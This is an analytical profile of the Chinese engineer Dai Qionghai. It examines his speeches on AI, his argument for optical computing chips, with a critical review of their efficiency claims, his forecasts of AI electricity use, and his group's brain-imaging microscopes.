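# Dai Qionghai on AI development, ethics and governance in China

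## Dai Qionghai's career and public offices

Dai Qionghai (戴琼海), born in December 1964, is a Chinese engineer who builds cameras and microscopes that depend on software as much as on lenses. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and dean of its School of Information Science and Technology. He is also a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and chairman of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for the field. In speeches he has argued that a shortage of computing power is holding AI back, that chips that calculate with light could ease the shortage, and that the next algorithms should draw on how the brain works.

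None of these posts lets him make rules. In China the legislature, the State Council (the cabinet) and its agencies do that, and scientists reach them through academies, learned societies and advisory bodies. How much Dai's opinions on AI matter depends on how much influence his positions in that system give him. The press has reported those opinions only in summary, which limits how well an outsider can know them.

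### From automation to computational imaging

According to Tsinghua University's *戴琼海院士* ("Academician Dai Qionghai"), he received his first degree in engineering from Shaanxi Normal University in 1987, then a master's in 1994 and a doctorate in 1996, also in engineering, from Northeastern University in Shenyang. According to other biographies, his first degree was in mathematics, and he worked as an engineer at a steel works in Xinjiang before returning to study. He came to Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher in 1997. He became an associate professor in the Department of Automation in January 1999 and a full professor in January 2005, according to Tsinghua University's *DAI Qionghai*.

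Two state prizes show how his research changed. He won a National Invention Award (second prize) in 2008 for techniques for streaming video over converged networks, which carry telephone, television and data together, and another (first prize) in 2012 for methods and equipment for reconstructing and displaying video in three dimensions. Such reconstruction uses the shift in a point's position between images from two cameras a known distance apart. The smaller the shift, the farther away the point. By matching points across many views, a program can work out the shape of the scene.

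Computational imaging generalises the idea. An ordinary camera records how much light lands on each pixel but loses other information, such as the direction each ray came from. In computational imaging, engineers design the optics and the software together, so the raw recording may be unrecognisable to the eye but still hold information that an ordinary photograph would lose. The sensor's reading *y* equals *Ax* plus noise, where *x* is the scene and *A* describes what the optics do to it. The software has to recover *x* from *A* and *y*. There are often fewer readings than unknowns, so many scenes fit the data equally well. The software chooses among them using prior knowledge, which might be a rule that natural images contain few sharp edges or a set of patterns that a neural network has learned from examples.

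Dai has applied this at very different scales. Tsinghua University lists billion-pixel imaging of moving light fields (the brightness and direction of rays together), for scientific observation and city surveillance, among his research fields. On a smaller scale, Tsinghua University's *戴琼海院士简介*, a short biography from his school, credits him with developing computational cameras for biology that may become important tools for research on the brain and the spread of tumours. A conference biography, ICNP 2026's *Qionghai Dai* (2024), describes the later work as mesoscale imaging, which observes living tissue at several scales at once, from structures inside a cell to whole organs.

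His views on the direction of AI also grew out of this work. Tsinghua, in describing his research, presents the imaging of neural circuits as a bridge between brain science and AI and a source of new ideas for AI. Dai therefore speaks about brain-inspired AI as someone who builds the instruments it would need. He also has a stake in the direction AI takes, because his own laboratory works on brain research and chips that use light, both of which he recommends as the way forward.

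The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected Dai in 2017. Its members, like those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, hold the title of academician (院士), the highest academic title in the country. Sitting members elect new ones for their research. The title carries no executive power, though the academies advise the government and Chinese newspapers usually mention the title when introducing a speaker who holds it. Dai's title recognises his achievements in engineering rather than expertise in policy. The IEEE, an international society of electrical and electronics engineers, has since made him a Fellow, a grade it gives to no more than 0.1% of its members in any year. According to ijiwei, a Chinese electronics news site, the citation is for contributions to three-dimensional content understanding and computational imaging, and neither honour was for work on large language models.

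### What the posts are

As dean, Dai oversees the part of Tsinghua that teaches and studies computing, electronics and automation. It is unclear when he took the post, but Tsinghua already called him dean in its report on a conference that opened in Hangzhou on 25 July 2020. He also directs the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology and, according to the conference biography, Tsinghua's Institute of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The university's institute for the international governance of AI lists him among its chief scientists, though the listing alone does not show what he thinks about governance.

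Dai's chairmanship of CAAI makes him a spokesman for the field. The association was founded in 1981. The Extenics Society, one of its branches, describes it as the only national-level academic association in intelligence science and technology authorised by the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers such societies. Like other learned societies, it runs conferences and honours researchers. In 2022, it chose 13 scientists for an elected grade of membership after nomination by existing holders, a committee's review and a vote, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association* (2022). CAAI is not a regulator, so it cannot license models, inspect companies or impose fines, and its chairman's speeches do not announce government policy.

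Dai's Chinese title is 理事长, head of the council, which English-language pages translate as either "president" or "chairman". The date he took office is not established. He held the post by July 2020, when he gave the opening speech at the Hangzhou conference, and still held it in October 2021, when he addressed the association's congress in Chengdu, according to Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021). The latest dated confirmation is from 7 September 2026, when Sun (2026), reporting for People's Daily Online in *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行*, introduced him as CAAI's chairman and as dean at Tsinghua. A call for papers for the association's Asian conference, due to open in Chongqing on 30 October, also named him as chairman, with the engineer Li Deyi as honorary chairman. There has been no sign of a successor since, so Dai was very probably still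 in the post in early December 2026.

China's State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) records that Premier Li Keqiang handed certificates to eleven new counsellors of the State Council, including Dai, on 19 August 2020. Counsellors investigate questions of public interest and send the government suggestions. The premier asked the new appointees for workable solutions, singling out employment, health care, care of the elderly and day care. He did not single out AI, though the role would have allowed Dai to raise it. Whether Dai still serves as a counsellor is unknown.

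It is less clear whether Dai has been a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). People's Daily Online's *CPPCC prioritizes education and talent development for innovation* (2025) describes it as the country's top political advisory body. Its members submit non-binding proposals, and many prominent scientists have used their seats to put forward ideas on technology. No official list confirms or rules out his membership. The newspapers that covered him in 2025 and 2026 gave him no CPPCC title, but this is weak evidence because they also left out his State Council appointment, which is a matter of official record. Chinese papers pick the titles that suit the occasion. Unless a membership list or a signed proposal turns up, it is safer not to credit him with a seat.

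### The talks

Most of what is publicly known about Dai's views on AI comes from two speeches, given in July 2023 and July 2025, and both refer to large models. A large model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, trained on a very broad body of data. To train one on text, developers show the network a passage and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the word or fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of these steps, the network can continue almost any text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Examples include ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

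On 7 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, Dai spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in a forum titled "Opportunities and risks for the general AI industry in the age of large models". The main account is *算法创新算力突围孕育新范式* (2023), printed the next morning in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily; the headline refers to a new paradigm arising from better algorithms and a breakout in computing power. The same issue carried remarks at the conference by three Turing Award winners, Yann LeCun, Andrew Yao and David Patterson. Most of the article about Dai deals with the supply of computing power and the electricity it uses, and energy use is the only risk discussed at any length.

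According to Wenhui Daily, Dai held that large models showed "emergence", the sudden appearance of abilities once a system passes a certain size. He also pointed to chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the newspaper's paraphrase, this let models run on logical knowledge as well as data, and made them useful for understanding and producing content and for solving scientific problems. His point about chain of thought has held up well. The claim about emergence was already disputed in 2023, because steady improvement can look like a leap if a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. For example, if a model must get five digits right in a row and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score on the whole task jumps from about 3% to about 59%, though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. The paraphrase is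 too short to show whether Dai had a view on this dispute.

The article is limited evidence of what Dai said, because it quotes only one sentence of Dai's directly, a claim about how much coal an optical chip would save. The rest is in the reporter's words. Some of it is attributed to Dai with verbs such as "pointed out" and "believes", but several passages name no speaker, including a forecast of AI's electricity use in 2030 and a description of an American brain-mapping programme. Those may come from Dai's slides or from the reporter's own reading. At least one unattributed passage was garbled in the reporting. According to the newspaper, the "state-space complexity" of AI has grown from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>172</sup> since the field began, several orders of magnitude more than the number of cells on Earth. The two figures are familiar estimates of the number of possible positions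 in checkers and Go, two games that computers learned to play well, and the larger figure exceeds the number of cells on Earth by some 140 orders of magnitude. A speaker may well have shown a chart of games, which the article then misreported as a statement about AI as a whole.

The second speech was a keynote in Beijing on 6 July 2025, at the 27th annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. Li (2025) covered it, along with remarks by two other scientists, in *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* for China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper. Dai began with the speed of adoption, telling the meeting that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months and DeepSeek 100 million users in two weeks. He described AI as a strategic technology moving from "horizontal to vertical development",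 which seems to mean from general spread to depth in the more mature technologies. He then turned to jobs, the difficulty of explaining how deep learning models work, sensors and robots, and what neuroscience might contribute to AI. The article's recommendation to use optics in place of electricity came from another speaker, Yu Shaohua of the China Institute of Communications, although it resembles what Dai had argued in Shanghai two years before.

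This report quotes Dai directly three times, on user numbers, on perception as the starting point of AI, and on the dependence of neuroscience on microscopes. The reporter only paraphrases his most debatable positions, that AI will not replace people's work and that language models cannot make decisions on their own, and "dismissed" is the reporter's word for his attitude to worries about jobs. The newspaper's wording also changed between versions. The Chinese Academy of Engineering reposted a text dated 7 July from China Daily (2025), under the same headline, in which a robot on Dai's video somersaults "flexibly" and computer vision takes after "the feline visual system". The 8 July version omits "flexibly" and has "feline vision" instead. The changes are harmless, but they are a reason not to base an argument on the exact wording of a paraphrase.

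For both events, the evidence is good for the date, place and main themes, fair for the general argument, and poor for qualifications, because a reporter who reduces a long talk to a few paragraphs drops the caveats first. Dai may also have spoken about safety at either event without a newspaper reporting it, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that he didn't. Both papers belong to the Party's press system, so their editors have some reason to prefer remarks that suit official policy.

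Coverage from 2026 is thinner. In early September, Dai spoke in Shenzhen at the China Intelligent Industry Summit Forum, a CAAI event. Sun reported that he described AI as moving from technical breakthroughs into industry and from the digital world into the physical one, through large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and robots. In the one passage that Sun quoted directly, Dai said that a technology's vitality depends on whether it can "solve real problems and create real value". He was speaking as a host, and the speech contained little that anyone present would have disputed. Dai's next scheduled appearance was at the China AI conference in Chengdu on 5 and 6 December 2026. Shanghai Morning Post's *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026) put him first among eleven named keynote speakers and listed the safety of large models among the forum topics, but did not give the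 subject of his talk.

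## Computing power as the bottleneck, and the case for optical chips

In his July 2023 talk in Shanghai, Dai called computing power the biggest bottleneck in the development of AI. Wenhui Daily explained the claim by comparing two growth rates. Computing power doubles about every 18 months under Moore's law, the long-running trend for manufacturers to fit more transistors onto a chip, while the demand from training AI networks doubles every three or four months. If demand doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 35-fold in the time chips take to double in power (2<sup>18/3.5</sup> ≈ 35). Dai said computing power had turned from a support for AI into a constraint on it over five years. At the same rates, chips would become ten times as powerful in that period, and demand would become about 145,000 times as great. If those rates hold, refining ordinary chips will never close the gap, and AI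 needs a different kind of chip.

In the same article, Wang Yu, the head of Tsinghua's department of electronic engineering, said that only Nvidia and AMD supplied the powerful chips that large models need. He estimated that if all 1.4 billion people in China used such models, the country would need at least a thousand times the computing power it had. The reporter wrote that China could hope to compete with Europe and the United States in chips that combine light and electronics. The article does not attribute that claim to Dai, but Zhang and Yu (2026) argue for it at length in *AI-Driven Photonics-Electronics Convergence for Information Technology*, presenting the merging of optics and electronics as a chance for China to take a different path in hardware and depend less on others. The Yu cited here is Yu Shaohua, who recommended optics at the Beijing meeting in 2025.

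The demand figure was already old in 2023. It resembles an estimate that OpenAI published in 2018, of a doubling every 3.4 months in the computing used for the largest training runs. It is also a popular figure among people who sell optical hardware: Nick Harris, chief executive of the American company Lightmatter, gave three months in Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?*

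A bigger weakness is that Moore's law describes a single chip, while companies have also bought more chips and written more efficient software. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to invest 75% more in 2026. Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, reports the agency's finding that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, those figures would imply about fifteen times as many tasks within a year. The true increase is smaller because people are turning to heavier uses such as agents, but demand has clearly grown faster than any single chip has improved, without bringing AI to a halt. The shortage has appeared as cost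 and electricity use, so Dai's argument is stronger on energy than on chips.

### How light does the arithmetic

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a nonlinear function (one whose output is not proportional to its input). An electronic chip uses energy for every multiplication and for moving the numbers to and from memory. An optical network does the multiplication as light travels through it.

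In the diffractive type, which Dai's group favours, a panel of pixels encodes the input in a laser beam by dimming or delaying the light at each point. The beam then passes through a mask whose pixels delay it by amounts chosen in training. Beyond the mask, the light from each pixel spreads out and overlaps with the light from all the others, and the waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on whether they arrive in step. The light at any point farther on is therefore a weighted sum of the light from every pixel, and a matrix multiplication produces a set of such sums.

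Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks*, a paper with Dai among its authors, write one layer as

*Y = T(M · X)*

Here *X* is a list of 160,000 complex numbers giving the strength and phase of the light at each point of a 400 × 400 grid. *M* holds the mask's setting at each point, and the dot means point-by-point multiplication. *T* is a 160,000 × 160,000 matrix that describes how light travels to the next plane. Researchers can train *M*, but the laws of physics determine *T*. Light of wavelength *λ* advances in phase by 2π*r*/*λ* over a distance *r*, so each entry of *T* depends on how far apart two points are.

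Several layers in a row multiply the input by a chain of matrices, which always reduces to a single matrix, so adding layers helps little without a nonlinear step between them. Detecting the light can provide that step, because a photodiode responds to the light's intensity, which is the square of the wave's amplitude. At the end, each detector or group of detectors stands for a possible answer, and the readout finds which one received the strongest signal.

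Other optical chips guide light through channels in silicon. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits the light into two paths and delays the light in one of them. The delay determines how bright the light is when the two halves recombine. Operators can program a mesh of these devices to carry out any matrix multiplication.

The formula also helps explain why some optical chips have such high efficiency figures. *T* has 25.6 billion entries, but the researchers can set only the 160,000 numbers in *M*. Counting the passage of light through space as billions of multiplications gives a huge number of operations per joule, even though the researchers can't choose most of the weights involved.

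### The Tsinghua chips

Dai told the Shanghai forum that chips combining light and electronics could raise computing speed by thousands of times and energy efficiency by a million times. Three months later, his group published measurements that match those numbers. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023), on which Dai is the last of twelve authors, describes a chip called ACCEL. Light from a scene passes through etched glass masks and lands on 1,024 photodiodes. A stored bit connects each photodiode to either a positive or a negative wire. The currents add up on each wire, and the voltage difference between the two wires is the score for one category. The chip repeats this for each category and picks the highest score, without converting the picture into digital form.

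In the main test, ACCEL sorted photographs into three categories (sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes) with 82.0% accuracy. LeNet-5, a small network design from the 1990s, scored 85.3%. ACCEL needed 72 nanoseconds and 4.38 nanojoules per image. An Nvidia A100, a leading graphics processor (GPU) of 2020, needed 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules to run a digital network of the same accuracy. ACCEL was about 3,600 times as fast and used about a four-millionth of the energy. Dai was probably generalising from this chip when he spoke in July.

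The paper also gives some support to the idea that China can compete in this field. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made ACCEL's electronics with a 180-nanometre process, which is about two decades old and does not need the most advanced chip-making machines.

Taichi, which Dai and his colleague Fang Lu reported in *Science* in April 2024, was a step towards harder tasks. It combines diffraction with interferometers and spreads a network over many small chips, because errors build up when light passes through a long chain of layers. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) gives its efficiency as 160 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Taichi reached 91.89% accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 kinds of handwritten character, which is far short of the general intelligence mentioned in the title.

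The training paper by Xue and colleagues followed that August. Researchers usually train an optical network as a simulation on an ordinary computer and then copy the settings to the hardware, which never quite matches the simulation. An eight-layer network that sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories was 96.0% accurate in simulation but 58.8% accurate on the real apparatus. Standard training works out how to change each weight by passing the error backwards through the network. In a symmetrical optical system, light carrying the error can go in at the front instead and give the same result. Xue and colleagues sent the data and then the error through the apparatus, measured both and calculated the changes from the measurements, which raised accuracy to 92.5%. The method was about 60% accurate at sorting greyscale versions of colour photographs into only four categories.

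Zhang's South China Morning Post article, *Chinese team creates world’s first AI training system*, called this system Taichi-II and described it as fully optical. In the experiments, however, electronics loaded the data and calculated the error and weight changes, and the light modulators refreshed only 60 times a second. The research paper shows that training on the hardware makes optical networks more accurate. Its prediction that the method will outpace GPUs depends on faster modulators and detectors.

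More recent designs can change their matrices more freely. *Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing* (2026), a summary by the optical-computing company Lightelligence, describes a chip from Dai and Fang's team that places a small tunable region beside a fixed diffractive one. The team multiplied 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by reusing a 32 × 32 core. The chip scored 97.7% on handwritten digits and 58.6% on a language-generation task, close to the 60.5% in simulation.

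In May 2026, Tsinghua University's *Progress in Photonic Deep Learning Made by Lu Fang’s Research Group* (2026) announced a much deeper network, without naming Dai. Fang's group detects the light after every layer and uses the result to drive the next, which stops errors from accumulating. With 100 layers, the network reached 85.2% on the full ImageNet test of 1,000 categories. The group also ran language and image models with 345 million and 192 million parameters, respectively. These results answer the old objection that optical chips can handle only toy problems, although 345 million parameters is the size of a mid-range language model from 2019. The announcement gives no energy figure for the whole system, and Dai's forecast depends on that figure.

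### Is a millionfold gain realistic?

ACCEL's four-millionfold advantage comes from a test in which the GPU processed one small image at a time. GPUs are built to process many inputs together, so this one was almost idle. Chen and colleagues reply that a self-driving car cannot wait to collect a batch of images before identifying what is in front of it. That is a fair defence for cameras and cars, but data centres serve many users at once and can batch their requests.

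The paper also contains a stricter measure, which counts only the operations that a LeNet network would need to match ACCEL's accuracy. On this measure, the chip's efficiency falls from 74,800 to 4,950 TOPS/W, which is still about 9,500 times the paper's figure of 0.52 TOPS/W for GPUs. Its speed falls to 301 trillion operations per second, only about twice the A100's stated peak of 156 trillion, and the A100 calculates with greater precision.

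The advantage shrinks further in chips designed for general use. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) simulated three common designs, including their lasers and the converters between light, analog signals and digital data. Some of the researchers work for IBM, which makes a competing electronic chip, but they chose assumptions they call optimistic. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives the figure for PACE, an optical accelerator packaged as a complete device.

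| Device | TOPS/W | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 74,800 | Chip and laser, every optical operation counted | Chen and colleagues |
| ACCEL | 4,950 | Chip and laser, LeNet-equivalent operations | Chen and colleagues |
| Taichi | 160 | On-chip efficiency only | *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* |
| Ring-resonator designs | up to 15 | Simulation with converters and lasers | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |
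| Interferometer meshes | up to 10 | Simulation with converters and lasers | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |
| IBM Hermes (electronic, analog) | 9.76 | Working chip | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |
| PACE | 2.38 | Packaged device with laser | *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* |
| Lightmatter processor | 0.81 | Working optical-electronic system | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |
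| GPU | about 0.52 | Figure used in the ACCEL paper | Chen and colleagues |

The rows differ in precision and task, so small differences between them mean little, but the fall from tens of thousands to single figures is too large for precision and task to explain.

Much of the energy use comes from converting analog signals to digital. In *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a study of an optical vision system, the analog-to-digital converters used more energy than any other part, even though light did most of the computing. ACCEL avoids most of this conversion because it reduces a whole image to three voltages. A large language model can't do the same because it needs thousands of intermediate results at every layer.

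Optical engineers reasonably reply that conversion matters less as the matrices grow. Multiplying *N* inputs by an *N* × *N* matrix takes *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out, but performs *N*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. The number of conversions per multiplication is therefore 2/*N*. This fits the claim in *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) that the energy advantage of optical processors grows with the size of the model.

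Lost light is one of two limits on the reply. In a mesh of interferometers, light loses a fixed share of its power at each splitter, so losses grow exponentially with the size of the matrix, and the laser has to make up for them. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the practical limit on matrix size at about 100 × 100 for two of their designs and 800 × 800 for meshes.

The other is memory. The calculation assumes that the weights stay in place. If the chip has to load a new matrix for each multiplication, it needs another *N*<sup>2</sup> conversions, which cancels the saving. Large models have billions of weights, far more than an optical chip can hold, because optical components are much larger than transistors. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes one remedy, analog memory beside the optical components, which cuts the number of converters needed for the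 weights from *N*<sup>2</sup> to *N*. *Low-power scalable multilayer optoelectronic neural networks enabled with incoherent light* proposes running several layers in one pass, so the system reads and writes data less often. Both would help, but the system would still have to fetch the weights of a very large model.

Noise is a less serious objection. According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), noise typically limits analog optical computing to 4 to 8 bits of precision, but many neural networks work well at that level. Chen and colleagues also reduced the effect of noise and manufacturing errors by including them in training.

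Dai claimed in Wenhui Daily that optical chips would cut the energy AlphaGo needs from a tonne of coal to a gram. AlphaGo is the Go program with which Google DeepMind beat the world's best players. The article gives no source for its figure of a tonne of coal per game. A tonne yields roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a five-hour game would need a steady 600 kilowatts. Even if some early version used that much, the comparison was out of date by 2023. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, played better on a single machine with four specialised electronic chips. If that machine drew a kilowatt, a five-hour game took less than two kilograms of coal, so better software and ordinary electronics had already made most of the saving Dai expected from optical chips.

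Reaching a gram would still be very hard. A gram corresponds to about 3 watt-hours for the whole game, including the search through possible moves, the memory and the control electronics. If optics eliminated a share *p* of the energy use, the total would fall by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), so eliminating 99% would give a hundredfold saving. A millionfold saving would require eliminating all but one part in a million. But Wu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Analog Optical Computing for Artificial Intelligence*, a review that Dai co-wrote, expected practical optical processors to be hybrids with electronics, and the electronics would still use power.

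The forecast is therefore best read as applying to one kind of task, in which a camera has to recognise a few kinds of object in nanoseconds. Dai's group has measured gains of that order over a GPU on such a task. For large models in data centres, the evidence up to 2026 supports hopes of perhaps a tenfold gain over the GPU in the table, and no complete optical system has yet shown even that.

### The electricity forecast and the data centres

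To show why efficiency matters, Wenhui Daily cited an unattributed forecast that AI computing would use 500 billion kilowatt-hours (500 TWh) of electricity in 2030, or 5% of the world's generation. The 500 TWh figure is close to a later estimate of about 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030, which appears in a summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report on the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

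The percentage is wrong, because 500 TWh would be 5% of the total only if the world generated 10,000 TWh. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global demand. That implies a total of nearly 32,000 TWh, of which 500 TWh is about 1.6%.

The 5% may have been a share of China's electricity. *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (Liao, 2026) reports figures from China's National Energy Administration showing that computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, 1.6% of national consumption. That puts the national total at about 10,600 TWh, close to the 10,000 TWh implied by the newspaper's percentage. The agency expects the centres to use about 800 TWh by 2030, around 6% of the country's electricity. The 2023 article may therefore have understated the burden on China's grid, even though it overstated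 the burden on the world's.

China's main response has been "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a government programme launched in 2022 that sends computing work from the crowded east to inland regions with cheaper power. It consists of eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Wenhui Daily presented hardware combining light and electronics as the basis for this network and a way to help meet China's climate goals, but operators have built it with electronic chips. By 2025 the country had 42 clusters with at least ten thousand accelerator cards each, according to Liao, and electricity use for computing at the eight hubs had grown by about 39.5% a year over three years. Renewable power has instead made the contribution to climate goals that the article expected from optics. New data centres in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Qingyang, in Gansu, get more than 80% of their electricity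 from green sources.

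## Brain-inspired algorithms and the direction of Chinese AI

Dai also proposed changing the algorithms to reduce AI's electricity use. Wenhui Daily noted that the human brain uses about 20 to 30 watts, as much as a light bulb, and reported Dai's view that "biologically inspired intelligence" (生物启发智能) would lead the next basic breakthrough in algorithms. He still thought highly of large models and attributed their emergent abilities to their size. But larger models need more computing power, which he thought was running short. He expected a new paradigm that would combine biological mechanisms with the strengths of machines.

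The argument is that better microscopes let researchers watch more neurons at once and see how they form circuits. Researchers then use the circuits to model how the brain perceives, remembers and decides, and those models suggest new ways for a machine to represent information and learn. In 2025 Dai told the Beijing meeting that neuroscience depends heavily on microscopy and, in Li's paraphrase, that scientists hope to turn what they learn about the brain into digital representations that open a new frontier in AI. According to a 2020 lecture notice from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Dai's instruments were to observe neural connections on the scale of a million to support new methods of neural computing, which the notice divides into "representation, transformation and rules".

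In 2023 Dai also predicted that AI centred on "cognitive intelligence" (认知智能) would get started in about ten years, around 2033. The newspaper did not define the term, which Chinese researchers often use for understanding and reasoning, in contrast to "perceptual intelligence", the recognition of images and speech. In that sense the forecast was too cautious, because large models were already working through hard mathematical problems by 2025. If Dai meant AI built on models of the brain, as the preceding passage of the article suggests, it is too early to judge the forecast. It would be hard to prove wrong in any case, since he named no task that such a system should be able to do.

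### What the RUSH microscopes record

Dai's group has worked mostly on the first step, the instruments. A microscope usually shows either a wide area or fine detail, because lens distortions get worse towards the edge of a wide view. The group's RUSH (real-time, ultra-large-scale, high-resolution) microscopes are meant to show both. *Intravital mesoscale optical imaging* (Wang, Wu and Dai, 2026) traces them to a state-funded project that began in 2013. The first version, published in 2019, used a large custom lens and 35 cameras to take two-dimensional images of a 12 × 10 millimetre area at a resolution of 0.8 micrometres, 30 times a second.

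RUSH3D, published in 2024, adds depth and needs only one 48-megapixel camera. An array of tiny lenses in front of the sensor separates the light at each spot by direction, so the camera records many slightly different views of the tissue at once. Software rebuilds the volume from the shifts between views, much as in Dai's earlier work on three-dimensional video. Pixels used to record direction can't also record position, so RUSH3D shifts the light very slightly between exposures to fill in the missing positions over successive frames.

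The software then corrects distortions from the lenses and the tissue. Many microscopes do this with a mirror that changes shape, but one mirror setting can't suit every part of a wide view. RUSH3D divides the picture into tiles, uses the recorded light to estimate how the waves were bent in each one, and corrects each tile accordingly. According to *Mesoscale Recovery of Microglial and Neuronal Dynamics After Craniotomy Across Wide Cortex*, a mouse study that used the instrument, the correction works for distortions of up to about six wavelengths.

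*Long-term mesoscale imaging of 3D intercellular dynamics across a mammalian organ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RUSH3D records a volume of 8 × 6 × 0.4 millimetres 20 times a second. It can separate points 2.6 micrometres apart across the image and 6 micrometres apart in depth. Dividing the volume by the smallest box it can distinguish gives about 470 million boxes, roughly ten for every pixel on the camera, so much of the picture comes from combining frames and from calculation. Wang and colleagues also compare RUSH3D with a leading American instrument, the two-photon mesoscope, which scans the tissue point by point with a laser. It resolves 0.66 micrometres but records only 0.7 frames a second over its full field.

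In the brain experiments, the mice's neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. The glow outlasts the electrical impulse that causes it, so the microscope can follow a neuron's activity but not each impulse. The team tracked more than 3,000 neurons over several days, according to Tsinghua University's *Clever 3D mesoscale microscopy method sees living tissues in real time*, and later reported recording over 10,000 at once. They saw activity across the cortex before a mouse began to move, as well as "representational drift", in which the neurons' response to the same visual stimulus changes from day to day. In other experiments they watched immune cells gather in lymph nodes and enter the brain after an injury.

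Dai told China Daily that using RUSH3D was like using 100 microscopes at the same time. He also told Tsinghua that it reveals the connections between neurons and their synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. The published resolution does not support the claim about synapses, because most are smaller than a micrometre. RUSH3D can show which cells are active together only in the upper part of the cortex, and it can't show how they are wired. Researchers need an electron microscope and dead tissue to map the wiring.

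No AI algorithm is known to have come from these recordings. So far, AI has instead helped researchers process them. Tsinghua University's *Breaking the Limits of In Vivo Imaging* names two deep-learning programs that the microscope relies on, DeepCAD-RT to remove noise and DeepWonder to pick out the signals of individual cells, and gives drug development as the next use. Representational drift might interest engineers who want a network to keep learning without losing old skills, since a brain evidently copes with such changes, but this is still only a suggestion. Dai has not given up on the goal, however. According to a March 2026 biography published by NYU Shanghai, he is carrying out a "cognitive computing" science-centre project for China's National Natural Science Foundation.

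### The American attempt to learn from a cubic millimetre

Wenhui Daily illustrated the whole plan with an American programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set it up to map the circuits in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex and use them to improve AI. The passage is in the reporter's voice, but the programme's aims closely match Dai's. IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) describes a search for "data representations, transformations, and learning rules", almost the same list as in Dai's 2020 lecture notice. The newspaper put the cost at several hundred million dollars, while Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* put it at $100 million at the launch.

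Bae, Baptiste and colleagues published the main results in April 2025 in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They first recorded about 76,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns. They then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, working shifts around the clock for 12 days in case the machine failed. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months. Neural networks traced the cells through the images, and people corrected some tracings by hand. The resulting map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

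Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to study which neurons connect. Neighbouring neurons tend to respond alike and also have more chances to touch, so simply comparing connected and unconnected neurons would be misleading. For each of 148 carefully checked neurons, the researchers therefore compared the cells it connected to with cells that came within five micrometres of its outgoing fibre but formed no synapse with it. The connected cells' responses were more similar to the neuron's own. The researchers also trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, which let them separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Only the first of these predicted which close neighbours formed synapses.

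They then trained artificial networks on a simple classification task without building in this rule. The networks developed the same pattern, about as strongly as the mouse had. Breaking connections between similar units hurt performance more than breaking random ones. Dai could take this as evidence that brains and machines share principles, which would make it easier to apply ideas from one to the other. The result is less encouraging for an engineer, because ordinary training had already produced the pattern that the map revealed.

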